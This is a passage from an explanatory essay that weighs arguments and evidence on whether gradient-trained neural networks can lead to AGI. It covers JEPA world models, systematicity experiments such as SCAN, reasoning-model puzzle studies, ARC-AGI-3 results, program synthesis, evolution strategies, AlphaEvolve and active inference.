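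David Silver, Sutton's former student, is making a similar bet. Transformer reports that in April 2026 he raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a startup with no product yet. His main precedent is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and beat the leading chess program. AlphaZero combined a neural network trained by gradient descent with a search over moves. In Transformer's judgement, researchers pursuing reinforcement learning or world models still trust large layered networks, given better data and learning algorithms.

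OaK and JEPA both plan with a learned model of consequences, but V-JEPA 2 learned mainly by watching video, while an OaK agent would learn mostly by acting.

### Scoring answers and generating worlds

*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) presents energy-based models as part of the foundation of LeCun's proposed architecture. In V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, the score, or energy, is the distance between the predicted state and the goal, so lower is better.

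Energy-Based Transformers apply the idea to the kind of network that language models already use. The transformer reads a context *x* and a guess *y*, scores how well they match, and improves the guess by following the gradient of the score:

$$y\leftarrow y-\alpha\,\nabla_y E(x,y)$$

where α sets the size of each step. When the model works on text, *y* is a set of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the improved guess matches the word that actually came next. The model can spend more steps on a harder token, which answers LeCun's complaint about a single pass. It remains an autoregressive transformer that learns from text.

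Generative world models still try to produce the future as people would see it, an aim LeCun rejects. Google's Genie 3 turns a written prompt into an interactive scene, but according to Transformer, an agent can do little there beyond walking and jumping, and only for a few minutes. PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, takes a starting scene and a written action and produces a video of what follows. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the model first predicts the change in an internal representation and then reconstructs the visible result, so that people can check the prediction against what really happens. The first step resembles a JEPA. The reconstruction takes extra computation, but it ties the representation to recorded data, which is one way to avoid collapse.

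### What each proposal drops and keeps

| Proposal | Tokens from a vocabulary | Auto-regression | Generating raw data | Transformer | Text | Gradient training | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, learning from video | Drops | Drops | Drops | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Keeps |
| V-JEPA 2-AC and H-JEPA, planning | Drops | Keeps, for predicted states | Drops | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Keeps |
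| Energy-Based Transformer for text | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| OaK | Drops | Optional | Drops | Optional | Drops | Keeps, without an end | Keeps |
| Generative world models | Varies | Varies | Keeps | Usually keeps | Often keeps, for instructions | Keeps | Keeps |

V-JEPA 2 uses transformers for both its encoder and its predictors, though LeCun's general design doesn't require them. Its video blocks are also called tokens, but they are continuous vectors rather than entries in a fixed list. The last two columns hardly vary. A critic who rejects gradient training altogether needs other candidates, such as evolved networks or program search.

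### What a JEPA success would prove

If a JEPA reached human level in the physical world and language models did not, LeCun's critique of language models would look right. But his research programme doesn't support the view that deep learning is a dead end, because its success would refute that view.

A complaint about efficiency would be harder to refute. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. It then needed only 62 hours of robot recordings, but it still failed to grasp a box three times out of four.

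If a JEPA succeeded, it would also be unclear which change was responsible, since a JEPA differs from a language model in its data, training target and way of choosing actions. To test the training target alone, researchers could train two transformers of the same size on the same video and robot recordings, one to predict pixels or image tokens and the other to predict representations, and give both the same planning time. If predicting representations worked clearly better, that would support LeCun's objection to generation. To test planning by search alone, they could give a language model that reads images the same search program and compare it with the same model answering directly.

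A test of whether JEPAs can do something language models cannot should use LeCun's own standard. In the keynote, he said that intelligence is how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn, and he gave the example of a ten-year-old who clears a table and loads a dishwasher almost without being taught. A fair test would put a JEPA-based robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and state the goal in words, without pictures of the intermediate steps or help with the camera. It would compare the JEPA with a vision-language-action model that had the same robot data and computing power. If the JEPA succeeded and the other model failed at every size its developers tried, that would be strong evidence against language models as a basis for robots.

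It would provide little evidence about work done on a computer, where agents built on language models already complete some programming tasks that take skilled people many hours. Transformer reports that AMI hopes its world models will eventually simulate cause and effect outside the physical world too, for goals such as launching a product in a new market. To show an advantage in computer work, a JEPA would have to predict the results of emails, purchases or changes to software, and avoid serious mistakes that a language-model agent with the same tools and information makes.

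## What are the arguments against gradient-trained networks as such?

An argument against all gradient-trained networks would apply to LeCun's JEPA as much as to a chatbot. Philosophers and psychologists made such arguments decades before language models existed.

### Thoughts that come in families

Connectionism is the view that networks of simple units can explain the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing brings the ability to think related things, so anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog". They argued that the mind can do this because it builds thoughts from reusable parts, as a sentence is built from words, and applies the same operations to any thought with the right structure. They described a network as a set of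 units that add up incoming signals, with weights as its only memory. Nothing in that description guarantees that a network that can handle one sentence can handle the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to the lack of structured representations, but not every network lacks them. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made many attempts to put structured representations into networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994), which disputes their argument, describes it as a dilemma in which a network that only associates unstructured items can't explain much of cognition, while one that processes structured items shows only how the brain might implement a symbolic mind.

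The dilemma makes their position hard to refute as psychology, because a critic can call any systematic network an implementation of a symbolic system. It matters much less for AI, since a developer would be happy with such a network. To rule out AGI, the argument also needs the claim that gradient training never produces one. A network that learned to recombine familiar parts reliably would refute that claim.

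### Copying an odd number

In 1997, the psychologist Gary Marcus trained small networks to copy a number, so that 12 gives 12, an experiment he recalls in *Deep Learning* (2018). Each network had one input node and one output node for each binary digit, and he trained them only on even numbers. They copied even numbers, including some they had never seen, but failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example.

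The training rule explains the error. If *a* is the activity of an input node, *w* a weight leading out of it and δ the error signal at the other end, each training step changes the weight by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\delta\,a$$

During training on even numbers, the input node for the last binary digit is always 0, so the weights leading out of it never change. The output node for that digit learns to stay at 0 whatever the input. Given 15 (1111 in binary), the network therefore returns 14 (1110). Marcus found that adding units and layers didn't help. He concluded that such networks can fill gaps within their "training space", the region around their examples, but can't go beyond it.

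The rules "copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" fit the even numbers in the training data equally well, so any learner needs a built-in preference to choose between them. A network's preferences come partly from its wiring. If the network had used the same weights for every digit, learning to copy the other digits would have taught it to copy the last one. Marcus grants that convolution, LeCun's technique of reusing weights across an image, solves a related problem for objects that change position, but he doesn't consider it a general solution.

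His experiment therefore shows a weakness of networks with separate weights for each input, which many gradient-trained networks don't have. Recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step, and in experiments by Delétang and colleagues they computed parity perfectly on strings far longer than any they were trained on. This refutes the claim that no gradient-trained network can go beyond its training examples.

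Marcus's 2018 conclusion was more moderate. He listed ten concerns about deep learning and traced many of them to poor generalization, but wanted to supplement deep learning with other methods rather than abandon it. He cited a system that had learned the video game Breakout and failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. In another case, adding one distracting sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 reading systems from 75% to 36%. A network that generalized reliably outside its training data without help would refute the claim that networks need supplementing. However, what counts as outside the training data is much less obvious for a model trained on trillions of tokens from the web than it was in Marcus's number experiment.

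### "Jump" and "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017) built a larger test called SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network reads a command such as "jump left twice" and must write out the corresponding actions. The language has 13 words and about 21,000 commands. They trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations, with and without attention.

With randomly chosen training commands, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right, and a network trained on only 4% of the commands still scored about 93%. In a harder test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, along with every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". A person who knows "run twice" would immediately understand "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right.

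The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, apparently because the action of turning left also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". In the best network, the internal vectors for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, but the nearest vector to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had not learned that jumping is the same kind of thing as running. Adding eight combinations with "jump" to the training data raised the score to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks generalized, but only gradually, whereas a learner that had found the rule would have needed just one example.

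Even a network that had nearly mastered "turn left" was inconsistent. It carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni wrote that systematic generalization was beyond state-of-the-art neural networks, but they had tested only recurrent ones. Later work showed that the results depended on the network's architecture. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better, though their errors showed that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) found that a recurrent network that handled word order and word meaning separately did substantially better than other recurrent networks. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questioned whether SCAN, Lake and Baroni's benchmark, necessarily tests strong generalization.

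### Practising generalization

Six years later, the same two researchers changed the training instead of the network. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used meta-learning, training a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on many small tasks so that it would get better at learning new ones. Each task had a few example commands with their answers and one new command. The meanings of the words changed from task to task, so the network had to work them out from the examples instead of memorizing them. The weights stayed fixed during the final tests.

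| SCAN test | Best recurrent network (2017) | Transformer, ordinary training (2023) | Transformer, meta-learning (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random new commands | 99.8% | 100% | 99.98% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| New combinations with "around right" | Not tested | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8% | Not reported | 0% |

On "jump", the same architecture's accuracy rose from 0.7% to 99.8% when only the training changed, and both kinds of training used gradient descent. This refutes the claim that gradient-trained networks can't be systematic in this sense, and shows that the earlier failure had more to do with what the networks were trained to do than with neural networks as such.

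Marcus's claim still holds in a modified form. The meta-trained transformer failed every command in the test of longer sequences, and Lake and Baroni say the method works only when a new task resembles the practice tasks. Meta-training moved the boundary of the training space from familiar commands to familiar kinds of task. The network also had some help, because the method reassigned meanings among words of the same type, which requires someone to know which words belong together.

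In a separate experiment, Lake and Baroni taught 25 people a made-up language in which, for example, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant repeating the previous word's circle three times. The participants gave the answer required by the rules in 80.7% of cases, and the network did so in 82.4%. The scores are close partly because the network's training included the kinds of mistakes people make, at roughly the same rate. When the most successful version of the network always gave its most likely answer, it got everything right. Lake and Baroni have not tested the method on the full complexity of natural language, and they describe systematicity as at least an open question for models such as GPT-4.

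### Moving eight discs

In 2025, the dispute moved to reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size the researchers could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 and eight need 255. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one.

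Reasoning models had no advantage on easy puzzles and did better than ordinary models on medium ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

Marcus reports that Claude scored under 80% on seven discs and almost zero on eight. Small, independent errors can't easily explain this drop. At a constant error rate per move, a model that solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles would solve about 64% of the eight-disc ones.

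*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the answer format caused the models' failures. In its tests, models asked for a short program that solves 15 discs almost always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have been impossible, because Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens allowed fewer than two tokens per move. But the limit can't explain the failures with eight discs, which need only about 5,000 tokens even at 20 tokens per move. Writing the program is also weak evidence of reasoning, since code for this puzzle is widely available online. The paper describes its tests as preliminary.

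The reply makes a better point, which is that a long solution doesn't mean a hard problem. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas a puzzle with a short solution can require a lot of searching. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the starting positions in River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, had no solution. We can't learn anything about a model's reasoning from its failure on those.

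Later evidence suggests the weakness at carrying out long procedures is real. In the StateBench tests, newer commercial models also lost track of long lists of swaps.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus linked the Apple study to the argument he had made since 1998, that "neural networks of various kinds" break down outside their training distribution. The study can't support a claim that broad, because it tested only standard language models and didn't isolate a cause of failure that recurrent networks or JEPAs would share. Marcus concluded that language models are "just one form of deep learning" and that others might do better.

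The Apple study may not have tested unfamiliar problems either. Marcus points out that programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are freely available online. A model that has the method in its prompt and still fails has trouble carrying out a known procedure, which is different from failing to generalize to a new one. Marcus acknowledges that many people fail with eight discs, but argues that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. This is a higher standard than matching people. A language model that writes and runs a correct program would meet it for this puzzle, though he doubts that models do so reliably.

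A more direct test would train several kinds of network on the Tower of Hanoi with up to seven discs and then test them with twenty. They could succeed with a very simple rule that alternates between moving the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed cycle and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. If any gradient-trained network learned this rule, Marcus's broad claim would be false for the puzzle he chose to illustrate it.

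### Circuits and lookup tables

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to the networks' structure. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he says that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back. He argues that such a circuit has to be enormous to represent a general concept even approximately, and that it ends up as "a glorified lookup table" that needs huge amounts of data and still has gaps. As evidence, he says that ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

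The rules of Go show what he may have in mind. A player captures a connected group of stones when no empty point touches it. A short program can trace a group of any shape by stepping from each stone to its neighbours until it has reached them all. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of steps, so it has to handle long, winding groups in some other way, and its training may include few of them.

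However, a circuit can be much smaller than a lookup table. Computing the parity of 100 bits takes a circuit of 99 gates that each combine two bits, while a table of all possible strings would need about 10³⁰ rows. That circuit still can't handle a string of 101 bits. Russell's argument therefore depends on training producing something closer to the table than to the compact circuit. The evidence from the Manhattan taxi models is mixed, since one learned a usable map of the city and the others learned poor ones.

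The argument doesn't apply to all gradient-trained networks, because recurrent networks and transformers that repeat their layers do loop. A language model that writes out its steps also loops, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this can let a transformer overcome the limits of a single pass. Russell's description fits a Go network judging a position in one pass, or a chatbot answering immediately. But AlphaGo and AlphaZero are not pure circuits, because they also search through possible moves.

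The gaps in Go programs' play could also come from their training games, if self-play seldom reaches the positions that defeat them. Researchers could check this by training a looping network on the same games. If it had the same gaps, the data would be the more likely cause. If the gaps disappeared, Russell would be right about circuits, but the fix would still be a neural network trained by gradient descent. A feedforward network of modest size that human players could not exploit would count against his argument.

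### Fixed inputs, smooth objectives and shrinking gains

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, makes the most direct case against neural networks as a basis for AGI, which he defines as an agent that could do any intellectual task a human can, only faster and better. One of his arguments is that a network's input and output layers are fixed, and that changing its architecture means retraining it from scratch. Most networks do have fixed input and output layers, but a fixed format can still be used for a very wide range of tasks. For example, text can describe a legal problem, contain a program or give commands to a computer.

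The second part is not always true. Google converted Gemma 4 into a diffusion model, and Meta added robot control to V-JEPA 2, without starting from scratch.

Sublime also argues that gradient descent needs an objective with a derivative, which many real tasks lack. Reinforcement learning has a way round this. If a model chooses an action *a* with probability *p*(*a*) and receives a reward *R*, its weights θ can follow

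$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a)\right]$$

Only the model's own probabilities need to be differentiable, so the reward can be a yes or no, such as whether a program passed its tests.

His argument that gradient training has no place for hard rules is stronger. Training can make a network less likely to break a rule, but can't guarantee that it never will. This applies to every gradient-trained network, and matters most where a single violation is unacceptable. It doesn't prevent networks from matching people, who also break rules they know, and a network can call a conventional program that applies the rule exactly.

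His last argument is that repeated training, such as a system playing against itself, can't lead to an explosion of intelligence. He defines a quantity *L* that measures how far a trained network can handle problems beyond its examples. If *S* is the number of training examples relative to the size of the network, he assumes that

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S}\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lim_{S\to\infty}L=0$$

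These assumptions can't both hold for a network that generalizes. If a quantity never falls as *S* grows and ends at zero, it was never above zero, so no network could handle a problem it hadn't seen. Sublime probably means that the gains eventually shrink, which is plausible for a fixed network on a fixed problem. But developers can build a larger network, and if the gains shrink because the examples already cover nearly every problem, the network has little left to learn.

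### Learning from few examples

The broadest complaint is that these networks learn inefficiently. Networks trained by many small adjustments usually need many examples to learn a skill. Marcus contrasts this with an experiment in which seven-month-old babies learned an abstract pattern from two minutes of made-up words. Sublime also lists the volume of training data among the reasons neural networks are a poor route to AGI.

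Lake and Baroni's transformer could learn a new word from a single example without changing its weights, but only after practising on 100,000 tasks. The people in their experiment learned the made-up language from 14 examples, though they brought a lifetime of experience with language. Lake and Baroni accept that children don't learn the way their network did. If a network started from random weights, received about as much experience as a young child and then learned new words and rules as quickly as the child does, that would refute the claim that gradient training is inherently wasteful.

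## How far have methods that do without gradient training got?

Methods that do without gradient training have outperformed it at recognizing handwritten characters from one example, learning simple video games quickly and, in some tests, fine-tuning small language models. None has produced a system with nearly the breadth of a chatbot. The most impressive results come from systems that contain a gradient-trained language model, such as Google's AlphaEvolve.

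Some of these methods replace only the gradient training. Evolution strategies, for example, keep the neural network and find its weights by trial and error. Others replace the network with a program or a statistical model. An evolved network that reached human level would refute the claim that AGI needs gradient descent, but it would also refute critics who reject neural networks altogether.

### Searching for a program

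Program synthesis can solve a puzzle from two or three examples. For a small puzzle in the style of ARC, the programs might be written in a language with four operations: mirror the grid left to right, mirror it top to bottom, rotate it 90 degrees clockwise, and repaint blue cells red. In the first example pair, a 2 × 2 grid has one blue cell at the top left, and the answer has one red cell at the top right. The language allows 4 programs of one step and 16 of two steps, and the search runs all 20. Four of them give the right answer, by either mirroring the grid left to right or rotating it, and repainting before or after.

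In the second pair, the top row is blue, and in the answer it is red. Turning the grid would move that row to the right side, so only the two programs that mirror the grid remain. They always give the same answer, and on a test grid with a blue cell at the bottom left they put a red cell at the bottom right.

The search has no gradient to follow, because a program's steps can't change by small amounts. Changing "mirror" to "turn", for example, produces a different answer altogether. The search therefore has to try candidate programs, and with *m* operations there are *m*ᵏ programs of *k* steps. A language of 100 operations has 10 billion five-step programs and 10²⁰ ten-step programs.

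François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, made the case for this approach in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. According to the newsletter Turing Post, he argued that deep learning is limited in reasoning and generalization, and that writing a small program for each new task could be a key step towards intelligent machines. A system that must produce a new rule for every puzzle can't succeed by memorizing old answers.

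He has since left Google and founded the company Ndea with Mike Knoop, his partner in ARC Prize. According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, Ndea plans to combine program synthesis with deep learning. A trained network can suggest which operations to try first. If it gave the correct operation a 50% probability at each step, a search that sampled from its suggestions would find a particular five-step program after about 2⁵ = 32 attempts on average, instead of working through up to 10 billion. The gradient-trained network would guide the search, and the search would produce an exact rule that a computer can check against the examples.

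The language the programs are written in is as important as the search, which worked above only because someone had included mirroring and repainting among the operations. In *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, Ellis, Morales and colleagues built a system that learns its own language while it trains a neural network to search it. They used it to edit text, write functions on lists and find formulas that fit data. Chaudhuri's survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes a field of such hybrids, in which gradient-based optimization and symbolic search find programs together. Chollet's alternative to pure deep learning therefore still uses deep learning as a component.

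### GPT-6 Astra on Chollet's test

Language models have caught up on Chollet's own tests faster than the people who run the tests expected. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the game).

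| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider's | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed, and at least 96.7% on the provider's harness. The games were the same, so much of the gap must come from what the model keeps from one move to the next. Many reports compared the 99.9% that Astra scored on the provider's harness with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored on the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, both on the standard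 harness.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games the systems could solve. With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence against the claim that gradient-trained networks can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from little experience. "Little experience" here means only Astra's experience in the game, which came after training on an enormous amount of other data.

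Astra's way of playing also supports part of Chollet's argument, that solving new problems requires writing programs, but Astra learned to write them through gradient training. It described the games in its own shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned move, and tracked objects and rules almost as a program would. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

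In an analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. According to TNW, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Saying that there isn't yet enough evidence of AGI is a much weaker position than saying that deep learning can't generalize.

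### Programs with random choices

A probabilistic program makes some of its choices at random, so running it many times gives many similar results. Researchers work backwards from a result to calculate which program probably produced it.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, applied the idea to handwriting. In their method, Bayesian Program Learning, a character is a small program that draws it. The program fixes the number of strokes, their shapes and how they join, and adds some random variation each time. Given an image, the method scores each candidate program by Bayes' rule:

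$$P(\text{program}\mid\text{image})\propto P(\text{image}\mid\text{program})\times P(\text{program})$$

Suppose the image is a plus sign. One program draws two strokes that cross, and another draws four short strokes that meet in the middle. The four-stroke program fits the image slightly better, with a likelihood of 0.6 compared with 0.5 for the two-stroke program. But people rarely draw a plus sign that way, so its prior probability is 0.0001, compared with 0.01. Multiplying likelihood by prior gives 0.00006 for the four-stroke program and 0.005 for the two-stroke program, so the two-stroke program has a probability of about 99%. Running the two-stroke program again draws a new plus sign that looks slightly different.

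Lake and colleagues' program learner got its prior probabilities from 30 alphabets. It was then shown one example of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same character among 20. It chose wrongly 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people, 8% for the best network in the comparison and 13.5% for a standard convolutional network. The test shows how much a learner can gain from the right assumptions, but the comparison wasn't equal, because the program learner also had recordings of how people moved the pen, while the networks learned from images. Its programs are made of strokes and joints, which suit handwriting and little else.

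Language models can now supply the programs. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Wong, Grand and colleagues had a language model translate plain English into a probabilistic programming language. If someone says that Ann beat Bo at tug-of-war, the model writes code in which each player has an unknown strength, and a separate procedure works out how strong Ann probably is. People no longer have to write a new program for each subject, which was the main limit on how many subjects this approach could cover. But the system again depends on a gradient-trained network, and if the model makes wrong assumptions, exact inference will only calculate what follows from them.

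### Evolving a network's weights

Evolution strategies make many copies of a network, change each copy's weights at random, measure how well each does, and move the original towards the changes that worked. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w* = 1, and its reward is *R* = −(*w* − 3)², which is highest at 3. The program tries *w* = 1.1 and *w* = 0.9 and gets rewards of −3.61 and −4.41. It then weights each change by its reward:

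$$\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_n\,\varepsilon_n=\frac{(-3.61)(+1)+(-4.41)(-1)}{2\times 0.1}=4$$

Here *N* is the number of copies, σ the size of the changes and ε the direction of each change. The result is positive, so the program increases *w*. It also equals the exact slope of *R* at *w* = 1, which is −2(1 − 3) = 4. The method has estimated the gradient by running the model forwards, without backpropagation.

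The agreement extends beyond this example. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved that under certain conditions, including small enough random changes, the update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows. Because evolution strategies avoid backpropagation, they save memory and can train on objectives that have no derivative, so a network could learn together with conventional software built into it. But they still learn by making many small adjustments to a network's weights, so critics who object to that have the same complaint about them as about gradient training.

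The best-known success of evolution strategies with language models is on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models with only 30 altered copies per step, and the method beat reinforcement learning on all seven. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 10% to 60.5%, while GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, reached 32.5%.

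*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an independent check, used the same evolution code with another version of GRPO and got a different result.

| Model and study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
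| Llama 3.2 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored almost the same in the two studies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the second study as in the first. This suggests that Qiu and colleagues' version of GRPO was weak, although they had tuned its settings separately for each model. Across four mathematics and reasoning tests on both models, GRPO scored higher than evolution strategies in seven of eight comparisons, usually by 3 to 4 points.

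Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolved model lost about 10% on a test of common sense as training on Countdown went on, while the GRPO model stayed stable. They blame changes to the weights that were about a thousand times larger than with GRPO. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that most of the movement in the weights has almost no effect on what the model does, and they attribute the forgetting to overfitting instead. Abdi and colleagues had trained on only 200 examples per task.

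In Ba and colleagues' tests, which gave both methods about the same computation, GRPO raised accuracy more on a single attempt. Evolution strategies did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts and only one had to be right. In 15 of one group of 18 comparisons, GRPO left the model worse than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts. GRPO seems to narrow a model to fewer ways of solving a problem, which matters if a checker can pick out the right answer from many.

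All these models had already been pretrained with gradients, which may be why 30 copies are enough. According to one explanation described in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), relatively few directions in a trained model's billions of weights matter for fine-tuning, so random changes find them quickly.

Training from scratch is much harder. Sarkar and colleagues evolved a small recurrent language model whose weights are all 8-bit integers, which are awkward for backpropagation. With 1,048,576 altered copies at each step, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a small transformer trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. The evolved model used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the two networks differ in design as well as training. Both losses are high. The small language model in Teoh's experiments had a loss of about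 3.4 bits per token, which is far lower per byte because a token usually covers several bytes, though it was measured on different text.

### Evolving programs with a language model

AlphaEvolve evolves programs instead of neural network weights. The user provides a working algorithm and a goal. Google's Gemini model proposes changes to the code, software runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

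AlphaEvolve's standard example is matrix multiplication. The school method multiplies two 2 × 2 grids of numbers with 8 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs 7, and applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 grids with 49. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48. The saving compounds when a computer splits large grids into smaller ones, so multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 grids takes about 12% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method. Google tried AlphaEvolve on 54 grid sizes, and it matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. Its 48-multiplication method used complex numbers, and *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a version without them.

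A later paper, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), used AlphaEvolve to study how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two matrices must grow with their size. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one GPU and produced an upper bound on this growth rate, and each new program started from the best solution its parent had found. The researchers then recalculated the best bound in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors. Because of such checks, the language model can make many bad suggestions without harming the result.

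AlphaEvolve still relies on gradient descent, which was used to train Gemini. In the work on small grids, the program that AlphaEvolve rewrote was also a gradient-based optimizer. Selection by score replaces gradient descent only at the level of whole programs. AlphaEvolve's success is therefore good evidence for combining a language model with search, but only weak evidence that evolution could work without the language model. Running the same search with random code edits in place of Gemini's would separate the two contributions, though most random edits break a program.

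Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses from mathematics to power grids and Google's own computing infrastructure. All of them need a score that software can calculate. A user could evolve a delivery schedule with AlphaEvolve, but not an answer to a question that nobody knows how to grade.

### Acting to reduce surprise

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed as a theory of the brain, departs further from the current paradigm. On his account, an agent has a model of the world and tries to avoid surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A language model's loss on a token is calculated the same way. An agent can reduce surprise by improving its model or by acting to bring about what it expects and prefers. Exact surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the agent minimizes an upper bound on it,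 called free energy.

When it plans, the agent gives each possible course of action π a score and picks the lowest:

$$G(\pi)=-\left(\text{expected utility}+\text{expected information gain}\right)$$

Suppose an agent can open one of two doors. It has opened the left door many times and knows that it gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. It has never opened the right door, which is equally likely to give that reward always or never. Both doors have an expected utility of 0.5. Opening the left door teaches the agent nothing, but opening the right one shows which kind of door it is, an information gain of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Each door's score is minus the sum of its expected utility and information gain, and the agent picks the lower score. The left door scores −0.5 and the right door −1.19, so the agent opens the right one. The formula itself makes the agent explore, while ordinary reinforcement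 learning usually needs a separate rule for that.

*AXIOM* (2025) presents a game-playing system built on this principle by the company VERSES. AXIOM contains no neural network and uses no gradients. It groups pixels into objects, sorts the objects into types, describes their motion with simple rules such as "move two pixels right", and learns when one rule gives way to another, for example when a ball is close to a paddle. It learns by updating averages. If a type of object has an average colour *m*, based on evidence worth κ observations, a new observation *x* changes it to

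$$m\leftarrow\frac{\kappa\,m+x}{\kappa+1}$$

AXIOM adds a new rule when no existing rule explains what happened well enough. For example, if a ball has always moved right and suddenly moves left, AXIOM creates a rule for moving left and records the circumstances. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge rules that do the same job.

VERSES compared it with two gradient-trained systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple games of its own design. Each system played 10,000 steps from scratch. The table shows the total reward, averaged over ten runs.

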